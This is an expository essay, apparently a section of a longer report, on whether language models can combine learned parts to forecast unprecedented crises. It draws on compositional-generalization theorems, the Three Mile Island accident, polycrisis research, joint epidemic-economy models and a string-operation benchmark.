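- **No interaction:** the two concepts affect different outputs. For every output, ∂f/∂zᵢ × ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0.
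- **At most first order:** they may affect the same output, but neither changes the other's effect, so ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0.
- **At most second order:** one may change the other's effect, but only at a constant rate. Every third derivative involving both concepts is zero.

The name "first order" is misleading because it describes a case where the effects add, as in the prediction of 45, and so don't interact in the sense used so far. The term c × a × b is second order.

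The guiding principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. It can also help a planner decide how to divide up a crisis. If failing power and a fuel shortage affect each other in complicated ways, the planner may do better to treat them as one part, "energy supply", but then needs records of energy crises in which both occurred.

The aim is for a model to get every recombination of seen parts right. If Z₁ is the set of values that training contained for the first concept, Z₂ the set for the second, and so on, the target is the product Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₖ. For example, if ten severities of epidemic and eight of power failure are on record, the target is all 80 pairs, even if only 15 of them have occurred. Brady and colleagues proved that a model reaches this target if it has separated the concepts correctly on the combinations it has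 seen and if interactions between concepts are of at most second order, both in the world and in the model.

A version of the damage formula in which a and b are severities from 0 to 1 shows why this works. Suppose the ministry knows the effect of each alone, and has seen the two together only in mild form, at 0.2 each. Adding the effects predicts damage of 10 + 4 + 3 = 17, but the recorded damage is 18. The extra 1 must equal c × 0.2 × 0.2, so c is 25. At full severity the damage will then be 10 + 20 + 15 + 25 = 70, although nobody has seen anything like it. The theorem restricts the form of the interaction, so the damage in a small region determines the damage everywhere else.

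The restriction is essential. If the true interaction were c × a² × b, which is third order, the same record would give c = 125 and damage of 170 at full severity. A measurement error of 0.5 in the mild record would also grow to an error of 12.5 in the forecast for the severe case.

The proofs go only as far as second order, though Brady and colleagues conjecture that the approach extends further. The proofs also assume that the generator is smooth, without sudden jumps, and invertible, meaning that its output reveals the whole hidden description. A death toll does not meet the second condition, since many different crises could produce the same number, though a detailed enough record might. In experiments on images of up to six simple objects, the researchers found that a penalty on interactions between concepts helped a network to separate the objects. They did not test this on unseen combinations,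 and they acknowledge that they have no effective way to enforce the restriction outside the range of the training data. They also doubt whether the principle applies to abstract concepts such as democracy, and a ceasefire negotiation seems closer to those than to the simple objects in the images.

### What the training data must have contained

Other theorems are about the training data. In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) assume that the way the parts combine is already known, and give two conditions for what a model must have seen to learn the parts.

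The first condition, *compositional support*, is that every value a part will take in the new cases must have occurred in training, in some combination. A ministry preparing for a severe epidemic during a blockade needs records of severe epidemics and of blockades, but not of the two together. The second, *sufficient support*, is that the other parts must have varied enough to reveal each part's own effect. If every severe epidemic on record happened in a country whose hospitals had already closed, the records would not show how many lives an open hospital saves.

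They tested this on images of two overlapping shapes. In training, one shape stayed in a standard form while the other varied, so most combinations never appeared. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average image. An ordinary network scored 0.948 on the kinds of combination it had trained on, but −0.5 across all combinations. A second network, which drew each shape separately and then overlaid them by a built-in rule, scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. When the researchers left a range of positions out of training, the second network's errors appeared exactly in that range. When they kept the two shapes so close that one always hid part of the other, its score across all combinations fell to 0.589.

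The conditions guarantee success but are not always necessary. One variant of the network violated the second condition and still scored 0.979. The assumption that the rule is known is a bigger problem for the proposal, because the record may not contain the rules of a new crisis. Wiedemer and colleagues consider this assumption approximately true for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language.

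Seeing every part may not be enough when the model has to discover the parts for itself. In *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied a "teacher" network that creates tasks by mixing hidden modules, and a "student" network that sees only the inputs and outputs. In their example with six modules, the student trains on tasks that mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. It then fails on tasks that mix 1 and 6, although each appeared in training. Adding tasks that mix 3 and 4 fixes this.

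*Connected support* requires a chain of training tasks, each sharing a module with the next, that links all the modules together. Without it, the student can arrange its internal units one way for modules 1 to 3 and another way for modules 4 to 6. Similarly, two relief teams might both record diesel as plain numbers, one in litres and the other in gallons. Each team's own plans work, and nothing in its records reveals the difference until the two share a depot.

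Such a chain takes few combinations. With 12 conditions, and five in each crisis, three crises could form a chain, whereas covering every pair would take nine. Schug and colleagues proved that the number of tasks a student needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. But their proof assumes that the student has unlimited data on each task and no more capacity than the teacher. It also assumes that all the modules combine by the same rule, so no effect occurs only when two particular modules come together.

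The precedents for the invented case include Yemen's closed port and El Obeid's failing power and fuel shortage, all of which occurred during war, but none involves a new disease. Records of COVID-19 in a country at war would connect a new disease to these other problems.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) showed in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that without connected support, different teachers can produce identical training data but different outputs on new combinations. No student of any design could then be sure of learning the right teacher from the data. When the training tasks did cover the modules well, ordinary networks learned to combine them as the researchers added tasks and made the networks larger. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but performance dropped noticeably when some modules were rare. This is discouraging for crises, because the conditions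 that matter most in an unprecedented one are likely to be rare in the record. Redhardt and colleagues also point out that nobody knows the process behind most real-world data, so which training sets would be good enough remains an open question.

### Substituting one situation for another

A learner can also predict a new case by noticing that two things have the same effect. Suppose a storm and a missile strike each black out a city during a mild influenza season, and its hospitals fare equally badly. If the learner also has a record of a storm blackout during a severe season, it could substitute the strike for the storm and predict how hospitals would fare after a strike in a severe season.

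Chang, Park and colleagues made this idea exact in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2026; earlier titled *The Coverage Principle*, 2025). Two fragments of an input are *functionally equivalent* if swapping them has never changed the result in at least k recorded contexts. The *coverage* of a training set is every case that a learner can reach from a recorded one through a chain of such swaps. To reach a new case, a learner that relies only on swaps must have seen each pair of fragments it swaps in at least k shared contexts, as well as the case at the start of the chain. There is no reason to trust its answers outside the coverage.

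The main task has two steps. The first combines two inputs into an intermediate result, and the second combines that result with a third input to give the answer. The rules are random lookup tables, so general knowledge doesn't help. With 50 possible values for each input, 5,000 examples were enough to put every test case within coverage, if one shared context counts as evidence. In practice, one shared context was weak evidence, as networks trained on 10,000 examples learned the cases with several shared contexts much faster than those with one or two.

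Chang and colleagues also proved that the number of examples needed grows roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of possible values and k is the number of shared contexts that are enough. If k is two, the exponent is 2.25, so doubling the number of values multiplies the data needed by almost five. They measured an exponent of 2.26, which barely changed when they made the network about 20 times larger.

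Swaps work badly when one condition affects the outcome by two routes. In the invented case, a power failure adds patients by crowding people together, and it also stops the oxygen equipment. Two cities with equal numbers of patients are not interchangeable if only one has lost power, because its patients are more likely to die. Chang and colleagues call this *path ambiguity*. Their networks failed to master a task of this kind under normal training, even with 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. Training the networks to write out the intermediate result helped but did not fully solve the problem.

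These limits apply to learners that only match patterns, not to someone who can derive the second route from knowing how oxygen equipment works. Chang and colleagues mention other ways to go beyond coverage, such as recognising that the same operation applies at several points in a problem. A model could reach the same forecast through a chain of swaps or by understanding the equipment, so the coverage theorem is a reason to find out which it used.

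A model may fail even when its data are good enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that variety in the training data made image models better at handling new combinations, and that quantity alone was not enough. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, report that standard training finds solutions built from reusable parts only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Outside that range, training produces fragmented solutions, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. The model therefore still needs to be tested, even when its data meet the conditions.

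### Assumptions that a crisis may break

**Thresholds.** Suppose a hospital has 100 free beds, an epidemic would fill 80 and war wounded would fill 60. Either group alone fits, but together they leave 40 people without a bed. The demands add, and they interact only because their sum exceeds the limit. A model can handle this if it learns the two demands and the limit separately. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes experiments on functions of this general form, in which two effects are added and another function is applied to the sum. A network with a separate module for each input could handle combinations outside its training range, but a fully connected network was not expected to do this.

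Knowing the parts is then enough only if someone also knows the limit. The ministry can find its hospitals' capacity by counting beds, even if they have never been full, but it can't look up the number of infections at which an army would refuse to open a port. If every past outbreak stayed below that number, the records are consistent with any limit above the largest outbreak, or with no limit at all.

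**Feedback over time.** The theorems concern a single step from conditions to outcome, but in a crisis today's outcome becomes part of tomorrow's conditions. In the simplest models of an epidemic, the number of new infections each day is proportional to the number of infectious people multiplied by the number who can still catch the disease. The theorem of Brady and colleagues allows this second-order interaction. But each day's infections change both numbers for the next day, so the second day's formula contains products of products. The highest power in the formula can double daily, reaching 32 after five days, so a rule that is simple enough for the theorem over one day can be far too complex for it over thirty days.

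The remedy is to apply the daily rule thirty times instead of predicting the end result directly. Each step is familiar, but small errors build up. If cases grow by 12 percent a day, they multiply about 30-fold in thirty days. A planner who assumed 10 percent would expect them to multiply only about 17-fold, and would prepare for little more than half the actual number. The parts can also affect each other. If repair crews fall ill, blackouts last longer, more people crowd into the heated buildings, and the illness spreads further, including to more repair crews. A planner who forecast the blackouts first and the epidemic second would miss this feedback.

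**New kinds of part.** Compositional support fails outright if the crisis contains something that was never in the training data, though it may still be possible to divide the new thing into familiar pieces. *Learning by Analogy* proposes that generalization depends on breaking high-level concepts into more basic ones, and gives the example of someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice but can picture it after seeing a chicken do so. Similarly, a new virus has an incubation period, a route of infection and a fatality rate, and a model has data on all of these from other diseases. The ministry should therefore give the model its best estimates of these properties and ask which fall outside the range of known diseases. An unusually long incubation period might require changing only one number in the forecast. If the virus spread by a route that no known disease uses, the model would have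 no familiar piece to use for that route.

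## How the parts of real catastrophes affect one another

The theorems describe which interactions would cause a model that has learned only the parts to fail, but not how often they occur in real disasters. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow used an accident at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania to argue that some systems are bound to produce such interactions sooner or later.

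### The accident at Three Mile Island

In the station's reactor, water in a sealed primary loop carried heat from the core to steam generators. There it boiled the water of a secondary loop, which drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, normally half full of steam, kept the pressure in the primary loop steady. The American nuclear regulator gives the sequence of events in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's later book adds details:

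1. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because a cupful of leaked water had caused a false signal. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat for days after a shutdown.
2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pushing against closed valves. Workers had closed the valves two days earlier and had not reopened them, and a repair tag hid one of the two warning lights.
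3. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
4. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it was closed.

All this happened within 13 seconds. Water then escaped through the valve for 140 minutes, until a third of the coolant was gone. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This works when the loop is full, but steam was now forming in the core, and the pressurizer was filling while the core lost water.

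The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pipes can break when there is no steam to absorb shocks. They therefore cut back the emergency water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted, although the NRC reports no detectable effect on anyone's health.

The accident depended on an interaction between the water level in the pressurizer and the position of the relief valve. If the valve was closed, a rising level meant there was plenty of water, so cutting the flow was sensible. With the valve open, the same rise could accompany a dangerous loss of water, and cutting the flow was disastrous.

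### Complexity and tight coupling

Perrow called this a *normal accident* because the nature of the system makes such accidents inevitable, even if they are rare. He attributed this to two properties: *interactive complexity*, which means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expects, and *tight coupling*, which means that a change in one part has large and rapid effects on others. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in two competing designs, so the operators had far less time to work out what was wrong.

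Complexity makes an interaction hard to foresee, and tight coupling leaves little time to discover it. *Normal Accidents*, a summary by the American health agency AHRQ, suggests that many health care organizations are complex in Perrow's sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. In the invented case, a stock of diesel loosens the coupling between a hospital and the port, much as insulation does between the rooms in Simon's building. A language model can answer in seconds, which should help where coupling is tight, provided the model is right about how the failures combine.

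According to Perrow, the industry trained reactor operators only for accidents with one main cause, because the number of possible combinations of failures was nearly limitless. Yet practically all earlier reactor accidents had involved several failures.

Perrow's own article contains good evidence against his further claim that nobody can anticipate such accidents. In 1977 Michelson, an engineer at a utility that was considering a similar reactor, wrote a memo describing almost exactly what would happen. Pressure would rise in the pressurizer while it fell in the core, the operators would cut back the emergency water, and the core would be damaged. That September, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio faced a stuck relief valve and cut back the water. Their reactor was running at only 9 percent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any harm. So one person had derived the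 interaction from knowledge of the parts, and records showed that it had already happened. The manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, treated both warnings as low priorities.

Perrow argued that a warning only helps operators who know which accident they are in. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told operators to keep the emergency water running, but this proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the instructions went back to something closer to the old ones. The operators had many familiar explanations for each odd reading, and one supervisor recalled that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

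This makes diagnosis at least as important as prediction. If the health ministry asks a model about "a new respiratory virus during a power failure", the ministry has already made the diagnosis. A harder and more realistic test would be to give the model a week of raw reports, some of them wrong, and ask it what is happening.

### Organizations that avoid accidents

The main reply to Perrow came from Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and a nuclear power station in California. All were complex and tightly coupled but ran almost without serious error. Roberts counted an organization as a *high reliability organization* if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

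Later researchers, notably Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, attributed this record to shared habits. Staff treat small anomalies as symptoms of a larger problem and are slow to accept simple explanations. They pay close attention to current operations, prepare to recover from errors, and in an emergency let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank. These habits were scarce at Three Mile Island. When the pressure in the reactor building jumped, the operators blamed a faulty instrument. One supervisor believed on the first morning that the core was badly damaged, but told no one else at the plant.

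Both schools accept that complexity and tight coupling can cause accidents but disagree about whether good management can prevent them. Accidents seem to support Perrow and accident-free years seem to support his critics, but the evidence is hard to interpret because a clean record may only mean that an organization's accident has not happened yet. Air traffic control also became less complex and less tightly coupled over the years, so part of its success may come from reducing the conditions that worried Perrow.

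Research on high reliability is less encouraging for unprecedented crises than it looks, because the carrier crews it describes land aircraft every day and gain direct experience of many small failures. A ministry facing its first epidemic under blockade has no such practice, but it can still adopt the crews' habits, for instance by assigning someone to look for reports that contradict the model's forecast.

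### Three ways one crisis spreads to another

Perrow's accident took place inside one power station, whereas the invented case involves a disease, a war and a power grid. Some scholars would call it a *polycrisis*, a set of crises in different systems that affect one another, so that the total harm differs from the sum of the separate harms and is usually greater. Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it became fashionable after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023.

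Researchers who study polycrises have borrowed a classification from ecologists, who compared 30 kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems and found three types of causal link between them: common stresses, domino effects and feedback.

A *common stress* weakens several systems at once. An ageing population, for example, needs more health care and leaves fewer workers to pay for it. A sudden event can have a similar effect. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set off crises in both energy and food, and anyone who treated the two as independent would have underestimated the chance that they would coincide.

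In a *domino effect*, one crisis causes the next. The 2011 earthquake in Japan caused a tsunami, which caused the nuclear disaster at Fukushima. This is the easiest kind of link for a model that knows only the parts. A seismologist can estimate the earthquake, an oceanographer can estimate the height of the wave, and an engineer can estimate what the wave would do to the cooling pumps, provided that each answer reaches the next expert.

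*Feedback* occurs when the effects of a crisis change its cause. Polycrisis researchers see this in countries such as Venezuela and Turkey, where economic turmoil helps populist leaders take power. Their policies then worsen the turmoil by cutting the country off from the world economy, and the leaders blame foreigners. Feedback can also calm a crisis, as when people who hear of an epidemic stay home.

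Some critics of the concept of polycrisis think it hides the role of capitalist interests, and others think it is a new word for something old. Its defenders accept that the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008 were also polycrises, but argue that the world is now far more connected. They point out that trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, though inflation accounts for part of that growth. If the critics are right that polycrises are not new, that helps the proposal, because the older cases would serve as precedents.

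A more serious weakness is that the classification does not measure anything. Its defenders concede that it is unclear exactly how today's crises are connected. The World Economic Forum bases its maps of global risks on surveys of business leaders, and the lines on them show which risks tend to appear together rather than which cause others. A model could correctly label the link between an epidemic and an economy as feedback without being able to estimate its strength.

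### An epidemic that empties the shops

A small calculation shows how much the strength matters. Suppose a new disease has a *reproduction number* of 2.5, meaning that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average while almost everyone can still catch it. One case leads to 2.5 more, then about 6, and about 9,500 in the tenth round. In a standard epidemic model where recovery gives lasting immunity, about 23 percent of the population is infected at the peak.

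This assumes that people carry on as normal. Suppose instead that they avoid one another as infections rise. Let I be the *prevalence*, the share of the population infected at a given moment, and let contacts fall to 1/(1 + 100I) of their usual level. Then

reproduction number = 2.5 / (1 + 100I)

At a prevalence of 2 percent, I is 0.02, so contacts fall to a third of normal and the reproduction number falls to about 0.83. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the epidemic shrinks. The reproduction number is 1 at a prevalence of 1.5 percent, so prevalence would reach 2 percent only if people heard about infections late. If they react at once and recovery gives immunity, prevalence peaks at about 1.3 percent.

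The same fall in contacts hurts trade. Suppose people do 30 percent of their spending face to face, in places like shops and cafés, and this spending falls in proportion to contacts. At a prevalence of 2 percent, face-to-face spending drops by two thirds, a loss equal to a fifth of all spending.

Separate epidemic and economic models together forecast a huge epidemic in a healthy economy, because the epidemic model omits the drop in contacts and the economic model omits the disease. The joint model predicts a much smaller epidemic in a depressed economy. It also predicts that the epidemic will last longer, more than a year if each infection lasts a week, because immunity builds up slowly.

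### Two studies that join disease and economy

*Improving policy design and epidemic response using integrated models of economic choice* (Du, Zahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a much fuller model along these lines. Its simulated people repeatedly choose between going to work, which brings income and more contacts, and staying at home. They weigh the lost income against the risk of infection, including its effect on their future. Their choices determine how fast the disease spreads, and they learn about its spread a week later, which affects their next choices. The model's figures come from earlier studies, many of them about COVID-19. For example, a typical person would pay about $6,000 a day to avoid infection, compared with an average income of $180 a day.

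When the researchers kept 75 percent of people at work throughout, prevalence peaked at 24.1 percent. When people could choose, the share at work fell as low as 60 percent and prevalence peaked at 13.7 percent. In a third version, the researchers fixed the share at 72 percent, the year's average from the version with choice, and prevalence still peaked at 22.5 percent. So giving a separate epidemic model the right average for work barely improves its forecast. The model also has to account for people staying at home when infections are highest.

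In the joint model, paying infected people to stay at home also slightly increased the share of people at work, a result that neither field would suggest by itself. Under the most generous sick pay tested, which added half the average wage to normal pay, peak prevalence fell from 13.7 to 5.9 percent. The average share of people at work over the four months of the policy rose from 66.7 to 70 percent, because healthy people were more willing to come in when fewer colleagues were infected. An order keeping half the population at home reduced the peak further, to 3.6 percent, but left only 36.5 percent at work.

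The result on sick pay depends on everyone knowing whether they are infected. The model has no symptomless infections, and nobody in it pretends to be ill. Du and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept that they have not fully validated against real data. The ministry in the invented case could not rely on the result until it knew whether the new virus spreads without symptoms.

Pangallo, Aleta and colleagues (2023), in *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested a joint model of the epidemic and the economy against the first wave in the New York area. They simulated 416,442 people chosen to resemble the region's population of 19 million in features such as age, income and occupation. They estimated contacts between people from mobile phone location data, and used official statistics on how much each industry buys from the others.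 The model linked the disease to the economy in two ways. As reported deaths rose, fear of infection made people spend less in businesses such as restaurants, and as businesses laid off staff, fewer people met at work.

The researchers adjusted the model until it matched the number of deaths and six economic statistics, then compared it with data they had not used. It reproduced job losses by industry well, with a correlation of 0.82 between simulated and real figures. They then changed one thing at a time to see what might have happened.

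Closing all non-essential businesses reduced deaths by 35 percent and raised unemployment by 64 percent, compared with closing none. Making people ten times as fearful, with the actual closures in place, reduced deaths by 50 percent and raised unemployment by 40 percent. Customers' fear therefore had much the same effect as a government order, so leaving businesses open may not be enough to protect the economy.

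Fear also changed the effect of delaying protective measures. At the estimated level of fear, a two-week delay raised deaths by 50 percent and lowered unemployment by 2 percent. With ten times the fear, the same delay raised deaths by 46 percent and unemployment by 12 percent, because the larger epidemic scared away more customers. Even an adviser who knew everything about the disease and the economy could not have predicted whether waiting would raise or lower unemployment without knowing how frightened people were.

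### Whether anyone could have known the link beforehand

Someone who thinks that crises consist of old problems can accept all these results. Both studies join a familiar kind of epidemic model to a familiar kind of economic model with a simple rule about how people react to infection. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a note on an aviation example, makes the similar point about Perrow that the interface between two parts can properly count as a part. On this view, a joint model is just two known parts and a third that connects them.

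But a link can count as a part even if nobody knew it in advance. The direction of this one was surely predictable, since people have avoided the sick for centuries, but its strength was not. Pangallo and colleagues estimated the strength of fear after the first wave, using data from that wave. They warn that even this estimate cannot be read as the effect of fear alone, because fear and closures arrived together and the data do not separate them. Their estimate implies that fear reduced demand in customer-facing industries by 14 percent at the peak. With fear one tenth as strong, the reduction would have been 1 percent, and with fear ten times as strong, 77 percent.

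How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. The following table repeats the calculation for the disease with a reproduction number of 2.5, but replaces the 100 in the formula with other values.

| Strength of the reaction | Highest prevalence | Contacts at that point, compared with normal | Fall in total spending at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reaction) | 23% | 100% | 0% |
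| 10 | 7.7% | 56% | 13% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 43% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 41% | 18% |

Raising the strength of people's fear from 10 to 1,000 lowers peak prevalence about fiftyfold but changes the fall in spending by only 5 percentage points. While few people are immune, an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2.5 stops growing only when contacts fall to 40 percent of normal. More fearful people cut their contacts to that level sooner, at a lower prevalence, but they don't need to cut them much further.

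A finance minister who knew that people would react strongly could therefore predict the loss of trade fairly well without knowing exactly how strongly, but a health minister deciding how many beds to prepare would need that number. A ministry can sort its questions to a model by asking for each forecast several times, with a strong, a medium and a weak link, and rely more on the answers that hardly change.

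The ministry can also measure the link once the crisis has begun. Du and colleagues mention an American survey that collected data on income, work and health in spring 2020, so such numbers can become available quickly. In the invented case, counts of people in markets might serve. But the disease in the calculation would grow about twentyfold during a two-week survey if each infection lasted a week on average and people had not yet reacted. The ministry can therefore learn how the parts interact, but perhaps not before it has to act, which is another example of Perrow's tight coupling.

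### Old routines in new emergencies

Researchers have studied how disaster responders combine what they know under pressure. After Hurricane Katrina, Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard of Harvard distinguished routine emergencies from crises. In a 2006 paper, they call an emergency "routine" if responders can predict its general form, however dangerous it is. Most hurricanes are routine in this sense, but Katrina was not. A crisis is an emergency with a large element of novelty. In *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (2017), Howitt, Leonard and Giles treat the two as ends of a spectrum, so an event may be routine in some respects and new in others.

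Tom LoBianco's article about their research programme lists three sources of novelty. The first is extreme scale, as in the Los Angeles fires of early 2025, which overwhelmed services with long experience of forest fires. The second is a hazard without precedent, such as COVID-19, which officials at first mistook for a more familiar kind of outbreak. The third is a combination of emergencies, as in Japan in 2011. Only the third is mainly a problem of combining parts. The invented case involves all three, because it combines a new virus with power failures that may be longer than any on record.

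A routine that works well in ordinary emergencies can do harm in a crisis. The Harvard Gazette (2005) reports Howitt's example of police and firefighters at a biological attack, where their training to rush in could kill them or spread the infection. They would get full marks on a test of whether they could carry out a rescue, but the test would not show that they should wait outside.

Howitt and Leonard recommend that experienced leaders give orders and follow prepared plans in a routine emergency, but improvise and consult widely in a crisis. They explain in a set of slides that no one is an expert on every aspect of a crisis (Howitt and Leonard, 2012). The response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill involved about 50 federal agencies and five states. The State Department had a role in case oil reached Cuba, and the Food and Drug Administration decided when it was safe to reopen fishing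 grounds. A language model may have an advantage here because its training data covers diplomacy and seafood safety as well as oil wells. It might identify the need for both diplomacy and seafood safety when a specialist in any one of these fields would not.

*Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management*, a paper from the Disaster Research Center in Delaware, states that improvisation is a significant feature of every disaster. It cites the sociologist Kathleen Tierney's view that an event requiring no improvisation is probably not a disaster. It adds that emergency managers have had mixed feelings about improvisation, because the need for it seems to show that somebody failed to plan.

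People often improvise by rearranging what they already know how to do. When a fire crew discovers that a garage fire involves dangerous chemicals, its commanders reorganize the whole response but use procedures they have practised. New York turned a convention centre into a field hospital for COVID-19 patients. SSRC's *Improvising Disaster in the City of Jazz* refers to decades of research on how organizations change their structure and take on unfamiliar tasks in disasters, and how new groups form to help. The Mercatus Center's *Best Responders* identifies Wal-Mart and the US Coast Guard as organizations that improvised successfully after Katrina, when the federal emergency agency failed badly.

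This is encouraging for the proposal, since people do handle new situations with old skills. But case studies of success do not show how often improvisation fails. Responders can also see the results of each step and change course, which a model writing a plan in advance cannot do. Howitt and Leonard say that organizations in a crisis must "think and learn their way forward". Likewise, *The Risks You Can't Foresee* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2020) advises managers to look for anomalies first, then send in a special team or give local staff the power to act.

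The health ministry can give a model some of the same advantage. Every few days, it could give the model the latest figures for cases, diesel and visitors to the relief centres, and ask for a new version of the thirty-day plan. Each version should state what these figures will be by the next revision if the plan's assumptions are correct, so that officials can see early if the parts are affecting one another in a way the model did not predict.

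## Checking whether a model can carry out combinations it was never trained on

However often a ministry revises its plan, it depends on the model to combine its knowledge of disease, fuel and negotiation. Testing the model on combinations missing from its training data isn't enough to check this ability, because a new combination can still call for an answer the model has already learned. Pruthi and colleagues built a test that separates these combinations from ones that require a new answer.

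### Six operations on strings of letters

The test uses six operations on short strings of letters. *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order. *Filter* keeps only the vowels. *Mode* returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if there is a tie. *Shift* replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. *Concatenate* joins the string to a second string, and *union* does the same but drops repeated letters.

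Each task is a sequence of operations, each applied to the output of the one before. Six operations have 720 possible orders. The researchers trained small models on 80 percent of these orders and held back the rest, and did the same with shorter sequences. Training covered every operation, so only the held-out sequences were new to the models.

A *direct model* trains on the names of the operations, the starting string and the final answer. A *step-by-step model* also trains on the result of each operation and learns to write those results out. On sequences of operations seen in training, the models got 90 to 100 percent of new strings right, so new letters alone caused few errors.

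### Different sequences with the same effect

The six possible orders of sort, filter and mode have only two effects. The position of sort doesn't matter, because rearranging letters doesn't change how often each one occurs. If filter comes before mode, the result is the most frequent vowel. If mode comes before filter, the result is the most frequent letter if it is a vowel, and nothing otherwise. With "pepper", filtering first leaves "ee", and mode then gives "e". Taking the mode first gives "p", which the filter removes.

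*Composition equivalence* means that two different sequences of operations give the same outputs for the same inputs. A model trained on "filter, sort, mode" can answer "sort, filter, mode" correctly without combining the operations if it treats the new sequence as another name for "find the most frequent vowel". "Mode, sort, filter" tests whether that model can combine operations, because the sequence's overall effect is new.

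Orders can also be equivalent on some strings but not others. With "banana", all six orders give "a". The strings in the experiment had six different letters, so taking the mode first picked the alphabetically first letter. On random strings of this kind, "filter, mode" and "mode, filter" agree about 58 percent of the time, either because the alphabetically first letter is a vowel or because the string has no vowels and both orders leave nothing.

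### What the direct models had learned

To remove equivalence, the researchers replaced the six operations with six random substitution tables, each of which swaps every letter for another. They checked that no two sequences of tables had the same overall effect. Direct models got none of the held-out sequences right at any length from two to six, even though their training for length two covered 24 of the 30 possible orders. Step-by-step models got nearly all of the held-out sequences right.

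The researchers then added an idle step, an operation that does nothing, and the direct models became nearly perfect on held-out sequences of the same length as those in training. The tables were as random as before, but moving the idle step doesn't change what a sequence does, so most held-out sequences now had an equivalent in training. Researchers often add idle steps to make all their sequences equally long. Anyone who did so here without checking for equivalent sequences would have wrongly concluded that direct models combine skills very well.

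With sort, filter and the other original operations, Pruthi and colleagues could vary the amount of equivalence. They grouped the 720 sequences into families with similar effects, then chose how many of the held-out sequences would have a member of the same family in the training data. In one set of runs, direct models got 0.4 percent right when no held-out sequence had one, 10 percent when half did, 45 percent when 70 percent did, and 78 percent when all did. Gemma 3, a Google model with a billion parameters, showed the same trend after further training on the task.

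The near-zero score in these runs may have a second cause. Members of a family often end with the same operations, so holding back whole families may also have put operations in unfamiliar positions. The zero for the substitution tables is clearer evidence, because the researchers held back those sequences at random.

The scores also depend on how alike two sequences must be to count as equivalent. In the runs above, two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 percent of strings, which is a very low threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment with higher thresholds.

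| Share of outputs that must match | Accuracy when no test sequence has a counted equivalent in training | Accuracy when all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A direct model seems to handle new functions very well at the 95 percent threshold, but two sequences that agree on 90 percent of strings count as different there, so many of the "new" test sequences are very similar to one in training. "Filter, mode" and "mode, filter", which agree 58 percent of the time, would count as equivalent at the 50 percent threshold and as different at 75 percent. A tester who wants to avoid overestimating a model should therefore use a low threshold, so that even weakly similar sequences count as equivalent.

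### Unfamiliar positions and pairings

Step-by-step models did far better than direct models, but both got worse when the test put operations in positions where they had seldom appeared in training.

The researchers measured this mismatch with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For each position in the sequence, it is the sum over all operations of

P(test) × ln( P(test) / P(training) )

where P is the share of sequences that have the operation in that position. The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same in training and test. Suppose sort comes first in 10 percent of training sequences but 50 percent of test sequences, and the other operations keep their relative shares. The divergence for that position is then about 0.51. If sort never came first in training, it is infinite. Accuracy fell steadily as the average over all positions rose.

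Unfamiliar pairings of neighbouring operations also lowered accuracy. With the substitution tables, accuracy fell only when some test pairs were missing from training, but with the original operations it fell as soon as pairs became less common. The researchers attribute this to equivalence, which encourages models to learn shortcuts that stop working when the usual pairs change. Changing the sequence length disrupted both positions and pairs, and step-by-step models did well only near the length they had trained on.

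A crisis can also put familiar tasks in an unfamiliar order. Accounts of a war usually cover ceasefire talks late, after reports of shortages. In the invented case, the envoys have to settle which port will reopen before anyone can say how much diesel there is to ration. A tester can check whether the model depends on the usual order by giving it the same scenario several times with the tasks rearranged.

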